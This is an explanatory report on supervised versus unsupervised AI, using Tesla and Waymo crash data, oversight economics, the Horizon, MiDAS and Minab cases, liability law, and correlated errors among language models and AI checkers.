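In late 2026, Tesla had about 1.7 million active subscriptions to software that drives a car while its owner watches. Waymo, the sister company of Google that runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had about 4,000 cars. The product that needs a person to catch its mistakes is used in more than 400 times as many vehicles. Driving also provides evidence that trials of office AI lack, because people supervise the software for months and dangerous errors are rare.

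### Supervised and driverless cars

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when the system makes a mistake. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone ready to take over, but it only drives in the areas and conditions it was designed for.

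Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2 systems, despite their names. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that the driver of a Level 2 car remains fully responsible for driving it, including obeying traffic laws. Waymo's cars are Level 4. If one gets stuck, it can send a question to remote staff, but the staff don't watch every trip.

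### How far each has spread

In October 2020, Tesla gave some American drivers a test version of FSD, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

Tesla reported 0.95 million active Full Self-Driving (FSD) subscriptions in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.48 million a year later. Stumpf's *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD* reports that the number had reached 1.74 million by the third quarter of 2026 and that three-quarters of the cars Tesla delivered in North America came with a subscription. These figures don't show how often owners turn the software on.

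*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 US metropolitan areas in October 2026. The company plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The number of cars understates its reach, because a taxi works all day. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

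The gap has other causes besides supervision. Tesla's customers pay for their own cars, while Waymo has to buy its fleet and prepare for each new city. But Tesla's driverless service is also tiny. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that Tesla had 1,000 robotaxis in October 2026. They include the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals and began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, that September. Tesla can sell software to almost any customer as long as the customer supervises it, but it has to introduce driverless cars a few at a time.

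As an invented example, suppose a driving system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one mistake in 1,000. An uncaught mistake then happens once every million miles, so the software would have to be 1,000 times more reliable to do as well without a driver. The driver adds less reliability than this if better software makes them pay less attention and miss a larger share of mistakes.

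### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA spent more than two years examining crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was reportedly in use. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 of them, although investigators set many aside because another driver was at fault, the data were poor or Autopilot was not fully on. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

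For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Most of these drivers had time to react, but few did. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet they had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. In North Carolina, a Tesla travelling at highway speed seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. NHTSA thought an attentive driver could have avoided the child or hit them less hard.

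The investigators also criticised Autopilot for resisting when drivers tried to adjust the steering, then switching off its own steering if they persisted. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention with software that put few limits on how they used it.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States for a software update that added more warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

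This is strong evidence that some drivers stop watching, but it doesn't show how many do. Investigators examined crashes, so they did not see the drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time. They also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly send the company data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes in the United States.

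### Attention and takeover time

Studies of ordinary driving suggest that drivers pay less attention as they gain experience with partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to a small group of volunteers for a study published in 2020. After a month with a Volvo's Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as they had been at the start.

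In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for more than 12,000 miles and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. Over the month, they let fewer warnings escalate, but they also spent more time looking away or doing something else around each warning. They may have learned to satisfy the warning system rather than to watch the road. These studies, like the experiments on complacency, used small groups, and none shows that every driver behaves this way.

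Drivers also need time to take over, even after an alarm. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers, most of them in simulators. The average time was 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 metres. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or another device. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took over without any urgency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. People can react faster in an emergency, but they may do so clumsily.

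These experiments mostly measure how quickly someone responds to a request. A Level 2 driver often gets no request and has to notice the problem unaided, which is harder.

### Errors that leave no time

Since 2025, NHTSA has been investigating FSD for errors that even an attentive driver might be unable to correct. Its first notice describes cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped properly and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. A driver who relaxed after seeing the car stop would have had very little time to brake. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD gives drivers a fair chance to supervise it.

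A second investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the car's cameras. FSD has a detector, a form of reject option, that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA describes nine crashes, one fatal, in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later version of the detector might have affected three of the nine.

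In March 2026, NHTSA moved this investigation to a stage that often comes before a recall and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in which one of the two systems was reportedly on. Federal records of such crashes are partly redacted, and a system that was on did not necessarily cause the crash.

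### Do supervised systems prevent crashes?

Even if some drivers stop watching, a supervised system could make driving safer by avoiding mistakes that people make on their own. In 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute published studies of BMW and Nissan cars, based on insurance claims and police reports, that found little convincing evidence that Level 2 systems prevented crashes beyond the benefit of simpler features such as automatic emergency braking. The researchers knew which cars had the systems but not whether drivers were using them at the time, so they could have missed a modest benefit or harm. These systems were also much less capable than FSD is now.

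Tesla says FSD is far safer than human driving, and one of its charts showed 85% fewer crashes. A letter to NHTSA from Senator Markey's office (2026), based largely on a Reuters investigation, lists several problems with the company's comparisons:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. The second group includes many milder crashes.
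- It compared its cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of impact. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds, which covers more cases where a driver took over at the last moment.

All three choices make FSD look safer, though it might still come out safer than ordinary driving after correcting for them. But any such figure measures the software and the driver together. If drivers prevent most of the crashes FSD would otherwise cause, a good record doesn't show that the software could drive alone.

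### Waymo's crash record

The evidence for Waymo is much better. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo must report even very minor bumps, which people often don't report to the police. IIHS therefore read the description of each Waymo crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

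The table compares this study with two others. The insurance figures come from a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, as summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo publishes the third set of figures itself.

| Data | Driverless miles | Human comparison | Reduction with Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same cities | 68% for all crashes, 81% for injury crashes |
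| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Newer cars with driver assistance | 86% for property damage, 90% for injuries |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% for injury crashes, 95% for serious injuries or deaths |

The three comparisons have different weaknesses. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on the company for mileage data and on its own staff to judge which crashes counted. The results also varied by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

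Waymo's own comparison raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for the 32% that people don't report. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, which also leaves fewer people to injure. But the reduction was also 82% for crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, a measure that depends less on how many people are in the car.

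Empty miles matter more when comparing whole journeys. If a Waymo drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger, an 82% reduction per mile becomes a 64% reduction per passenger mile, compared with people driving their own cars with no empty miles. Taxis with human drivers also travel without passengers, so 82% is a fairer guide when a Waymo replaces a taxi.

The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so Waymo may have a smaller advantage over a sober professional driver. Waymo's human figures exclude motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how the cars would perform on an unfamiliar country road in snow.

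Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the average US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. Serious-injury crashes are more informative, since Waymo's figures imply about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

Crash rates also leave out other kinds of harm. The senators' letter mentions five Waymo cars that blocked emergency workers during a shooting. It also points out that NHTSA does not require companies to report such incidents or how many miles their cars drive. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

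### How Cruise lost its service

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main American rival until a crash in October 2023. Two months earlier, California had allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. An attentive human driver might also have hit her, but would probably have realised she was under the car.

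Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise showed it the video only up to the first stop, and that the department learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show the full video in several meetings but had internet problems. It also found that they did not mention the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators.

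The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. The chief executive resigned in November, and the company then dismissed about a quarter of its staff. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

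GM gave cost and growing competition as its reasons for ending the service, so the crash was not the only cause. The injury alone might not have ended it, since regulators also objected to Cruise's account of what happened. Waymo kept operating in the same city. Still, a single injury started Cruise's collapse, while 13 fatal frontal crashes involving Autopilot did not cause one at Tesla. Tesla can blame the driver when one of its cars crashes, but Cruise had nobody else to blame for the dragging.

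### What carries over to other AI

Supervision has probably helped other unreliable AI systems spread in the same way. A company can sell a coding assistant or a chatbot that makes serious mistakes if its customers agree to check the output, so adoption depends partly on how much checking they are willing to do.

Waymo's approach could work outside driving. The company removed the driver in a limited area, measured crashes there and then expanded. A firm could similarly let an AI agent issue small refunds on one product without review, while staff still approved the rest. The firm would have to know in advance which cases are easy, which is harder with customers' requests than with mapped city streets.

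Drivers learn about errors quickly. When a car drifts out of its lane at a bend, the driver responsible for it sees the mistake and can learn to expect it there. Nordhoff interviewed 103 Tesla users for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), and they often described turning the system off because they expected it to fail, for example in bad weather or heavy traffic. They were mostly enthusiasts from online forums, so other owners may be less alert. Chatbot users rarely get such quick feedback, so they have less chance to learn where the chatbot fails.

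Drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them a stronger reason to pay attention than almost any office worker. Yet some looked away for ten seconds or more. An employee who approves an AI system's decisions about other people's insurance claims risks less, but can stop and think, while a driver may have three seconds to react. The crash figures therefore can't be used to predict how many errors the employee will miss.

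Finally, regulators can see and stop dangerous automated driving more easily than they can most other dangerous uses of AI. Companies have to report certain crashes, police and insurers keep their own records, and researchers know roughly how often human drivers crash. California could halt Cruise's driverless cars within about three weeks of a crash because they needed a permit. Most companies need no permit to let an AI agent answer customers or pay refunds, and few have measured how often their staff made mistakes at the same work.

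## Who pays for the errors that nobody catches?

A firm that uses an unreliable AI system often bears only part of the harm its mistakes cause. The rest is an *externality*, harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. If a bank's software wrongly labels a customer a fraudster, the bank may lose one account, while the customer may be unable to pay the rent. The firm can therefore benefit from using a system that does more harm than good overall.

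### How an externality changes the decision

The task in the earlier cost formula costs $60 to do by hand, or $1 to do with AI and $14 to check. The AI is right 80% of the time and an employee catches 70% of its errors, so 6 errors get through in every 100 tasks. Running the AI, checking its work and redoing the errors that the employee catches costs the firm $23.40 per task. If each uncaught error causes a $1,000 loss, the errors add an average of $60 per task. A firm that bears the whole loss pays $83.40 per task, so doing the work by hand is cheaper. If other people bear the loss, the firm pays $23.40 and saves $36.60 per task by using the AI.

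The firm could then save more by ending the checks. If it bears a share *s* of each loss, its cost per task is 23.40 + 60*s* with checking and 1 + 200*s* without it.

| Share of the loss the firm bears | Cost by hand | AI with checks | AI without checks | Loss to others if the firm picks the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60 | $83.40 | $201 | $0 |
| 50% | $60 | $53.40 | $101 | $30 |
| 10% | $60 | $29.40 | $21 | $180 |
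| 0% | $60 | $23.40 | $1 | $200 |

The firm switches to AI once its share of the loss falls below 61% and stops checking once that share falls below 16%. In the last two rows, each task costs the firm and its victims a combined $201, compared with $60 if done by hand.

A firm may bear only a small share of the losses even if the law makes it liable for all of them. If half of the victims notice the error and a fifth of those win compensation, the firm pays for only 10% of the losses.

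Externalities can also make a firm use too little AI. Suppose staff do a task for $60 and make uncaught mistakes 5% of the time, while a better AI system with careful checking costs $70 per task and leaves errors in only 1%. If each error causes $1,000 in losses, the average total cost per task is $110 by hand and $80 with AI. A firm that bears none of those losses keeps doing the work by hand because it is $10 cheaper per task, even though it causes more harm.

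Competition can shift some of the loss from errors back to the firm, because customers who notice them may go elsewhere. It does little for people who never notice the error or never chose the system. Someone claiming unemployment benefits, for example, can't switch to another state agency.

### An economy short of checkers

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Its model compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result.

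The model ranks tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Automating task *i* costs *i*/*K*, where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI. Verifying the task costs *wt*/*S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes to learn whether the result is right, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment, and somebody has to be accountable for the decision in the meantime. Experience lowers the verification cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

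For example, if the wage is $60 an hour, the delay is 10 hours and experience is 5 on some scale, verification costs $120. A firm with a budget of $150 would pay for it. If experience fell to 3, the cost would rise to $200 and the firm would not pay.

Firms automate a task with AI when that costs less than paying a person to do it. People check the result when checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. These two limits divide work into four zones, shown here with illustrative examples.

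| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Code with thorough tests |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Long-term business strategy |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Fitting a kitchen |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Rebuilding trust after a family feud |

As *K* grows, automation gets cheaper and AI can take over more tasks. The verification formula doesn't depend on *K*, so many of those tasks end up in the Runaway Risk Zone.

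In the model, automation also reduces people's experience. They gain experience from hands-on work and deliberate practice and lose it at a constant rate, so their experience settles at the time they spend on both divided by the rate of loss. If AI does the work that juniors used to learn from, fewer of them become experts who can check the AI's work. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators in 1983. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits their prediction, but it doesn't show that the next generation will be worse at checking.

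The harm from unchecked AI in the model is

(1 − *τ*)(1 − *v*)*A*

where *A* is the amount of work AI does, *v* is the share that people verify, and *τ* measures how closely the AI follows what people intended. With 100 units of AI work, 40% verified and *τ* at 0.9, six units do harm. Firms deploy unverified systems anyway because they save on wages immediately and expect their own share of any loss to be smaller than the cost of checking. Checking also produces tools and lessons that help other firms, which gives each firm a reason to leave the effort to others. As the share of the harm that a firm bears approaches zero, so does the effort it puts into checking.

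### Which results depend on the assumptions

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the gap between what AI can do and what people can check widens because the cost of verification doesn't depend on computing power. If better computers also made checking cheaper, the gap might shrink. They do consider AI that checks AI, which becomes cheaper as *K* grows, but they assume that shared mistakes would make it far less trustworthy, without estimating how much less.

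The model's definitions also favour its conclusion. When a machine can do a check, such as running a software test, the check counts as ordinary production in the model. Verification then includes only the checks that machines can't yet do, so the claim that it depends on human time is partly true by definition. In practice, a firm that replaces two hours of reading with a reliable test has made its work easier to verify, even if the test is classed as production.

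How losing experts affects the cost of checking depends on wages. If wages are fixed, less experience makes checking more expensive. But in an extension of the model, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so checking gets cheaper as experience falls.

The model also treats each task as either verified or not, although the doctors and drivers in earlier sections missed many errors while supposedly checking. It therefore overstates how well human oversight works. But it is too pessimistic in assuming that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful output. Someone who reads a machine translation of a foreign web page benefits even though nobody has checked it.

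The conclusion about firms' incentives is more robust because it requires only that checking costs something and that the firm bears too little of the harm. If those conditions are met, it holds even if verification becomes fast or automated.

### The Post Office and Horizon

British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run local post offices, between 1999 and 2015, many of them for theft or false accounting. The cases relied on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon was conventional software, not AI, and its faults could make money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for these apparent shortfalls and prosecuted many of them itself.

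Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, repeatedly called the helpline about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him. In 2007, a court ordered him to pay about £26,000 for the shortfall and £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs, and he went bankrupt.

The law made Horizon's records hard to challenge. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. The sub-postmasters needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. Each sub-postmaster also saw only one branch, and many say the helpline told them nobody else was having problems.

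In December 2019, a High Court judge ruled that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024. The government has since paid more than £1 billion in compensation, which shifted much of the cost from the victims to taxpayers, long after the managers who trusted the system had made their decisions. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

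### False fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. It could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times their value, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

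The agency later reviewed its decisions up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made on its own, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff involvement may have prevented many false accusations, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

The agency had little financial reason to look for these errors, because false accusations brought in money. The state fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. After lawsuits and press coverage, the agency stopped making fraud findings without human review and refunded about $21 million. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages, and the state settled for $20 million.

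Horizon and MiDAS show that an organisation can spend years using a system that falsely accuses people, particularly if the organisation collects the money and the accused have to prove the system wrong. Both cases are well known because the victims eventually won, so they aren't evidence of how often such errors happen.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about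 the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from such officials. American databases had long listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances cut the school off from the base next door, and a satellite image from 2018 showed playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

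Military staff entered the site, along with other possible targets, into Maven, a Palantir software system that combines intelligence and helps choose targets. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it isn't clear why. If the officials are right, this was a form of automation bias, because the users took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

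The regional command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time for further checks.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added features to check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. The retired general David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Maven reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude at the time, but nobody has publicly established what part, if any, a language model played. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know.

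The wrong label predated the war, and people can make such mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. AI may have contributed at Minab by speeding up target selection and giving its users false confidence, but only the unpublished inquiry could show how much either effect mattered.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by failing to verify the target. The families are unlikely to be compensated, because American law generally prevents foreigners from suing the US government over combat operations. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that would help prevent such harm.

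### Blaming the supervisor

When an automated system fails, much of the blame often falls on the person who was supposed to monitor it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

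One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Investigators and the press initially put much of the blame on the operators, who had misunderstood what was happening partly because the control panel misled them.

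The death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, is a less clear-cut case. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also found that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings, and that Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving and had done too little to keep its drivers attentive. Uber could have expected some drivers to stop watching, given the decades of research on complacency.

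Blaming the supervisor lowers the firm's share of the loss (*s* in the formula). A firm that can dismiss an employee and treat the error as that person's failure has less reason to improve the system or allow more time for checking. Having a human in the loop may then protect the firm more than its customers.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that whoever hands a task to an AI agent must also settle who is responsible for the outcome. It says organisations need to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or missing too many errors. It also recommends stricter "liability firebreaks" for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. By this reasoning, a firm that asks one employee to supervise more agents than anyone could follow should be responsible for the errors that employee misses.

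### Courts

Courts have generally refused to let companies treat a chatbot as a separate party. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the sum is too small to matter to a large company unless many customers make similar claims.

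A disclaimer can still protect a company from liability. When a journalist used ChatGPT, it generated a false story that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI in 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the story. Such warnings leave users to check the output, even when a mistake would harm someone else.

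Larger cases have had mixed effects. In August 2025, a Florida jury put 33% of the blame for a fatal Autopilot crash on Tesla and the rest on the driver, and awarded about $243 million against the company, mostly in punitive damages. Subscriptions to Tesla's supervised driving software kept growing anyway. Lawsuits seem to have had more effect on Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. After parents sued over their teenagers' suicides, the company banned under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. It was also under pressure from regulators, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

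### Insurers

Insurance can spread the cost of errors, but insurers have been reluctant to cover AI under ordinary policies because they have little data on the losses it causes. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of business policy, which applies to almost any use of AI.

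An exclusion makes the firm bear more of the loss if it has enough money to pay. If it doesn't, the victim may get nothing, as happened when steamboat owners were too poor to pay damages. Exclusions could therefore make a large bank more careful while doing little to restrain a start-up with few assets.

Other insurers have begun to sell policies specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced one through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay out if a system performs much worse than it did in Armilla's initial tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, sets a safety standard for agents and arranges insurance for firms that meet it. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to increasingly compete on their ability to guarantee results.

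A well-informed insurer could set premiums that reflect how unreliable a system is. If the insurer in the earlier example covered the whole loss and charged what it expected to pay, the premium would be $60 per task and the firm would go back to working by hand. But insurers would need to know how often the system is wrong and how many errors the staff catch, and few firms measure either. The market for these policies is still small, and there is little evidence that premiums or exclusions have changed which tasks firms give to AI.

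### European and American rules

From 9 December 2026, a new European Union law makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, even if they were not negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes this too difficult for the victim to prove. In the Horizon cases, by contrast, courts presumed that the software worked correctly. The new law covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A person whom an AI system wrongly accused of owing money would usually have to claim under a different law. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make other claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

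European data protection law restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Adding a person who simply approves it may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires competent human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, which gave firms a reason to delay their preparations.

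The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims mostly rely on older laws about negligence, contracts and defective products. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so Air Canada's argument would fail there too. Other states have passed their own rules, but an executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

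American firms' use of AI kept growing in 2026, even as insurers introduced exclusions and courts heard more claims. Legal risk may have kept some firms from using AI without supervision, but the surveys that count users don't record this.

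## How can scattered errors lead to larger failures?

An organisation can usually absorb a few separate mistakes, such as a wrong refund or a misdirected email. Larger failures become more likely when the same mistake reaches many people at once, when managers relax safeguards because of a run of good luck, or when staff lose the skill to take over. An agent with enough access can also do serious damage with a single error.

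### The same error in many places

Michigan's MiDAS system, on its own, wrongly accused about 34,000 people of fraud because it applied the same rules to every case. One careless clerk could not have harmed so many people. *Correlated errors* are errors that several systems, or many copies of one system, make on the same cases.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of misreading a certain tax rule in any year. If each firm relies on its own accountant, about ten firms get it wrong every year. If they all rely on one AI model that reads the rule the same way for everyone, all 1,000 get it wrong in about one year out of 100, and none do in the other years. The average is ten a year either way, but a tax office or an insurer can cope with ten mistakes a year much more easily than with 1,000 at once. However, the developer can correct a shared error for everyone once somebody finds it.

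Using different models gives less protection than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

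Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become more alike. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too.

More recent models can agree even more often when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

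Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated models could affect job applicants. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, and even perfect models would have rejected them everywhere. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranks too low has fewer chances elsewhere if the other firms' models make the same mistake.

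### AI checking AI

Developers often use one AI model to check another's work, because it is much cheaper than asking a person. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same errors, both miss 10% and the second checker adds nothing. In general, the share of errors that both miss is

*m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share that each one misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses.

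| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.21 | 29 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 1 (always the same) | 100 |

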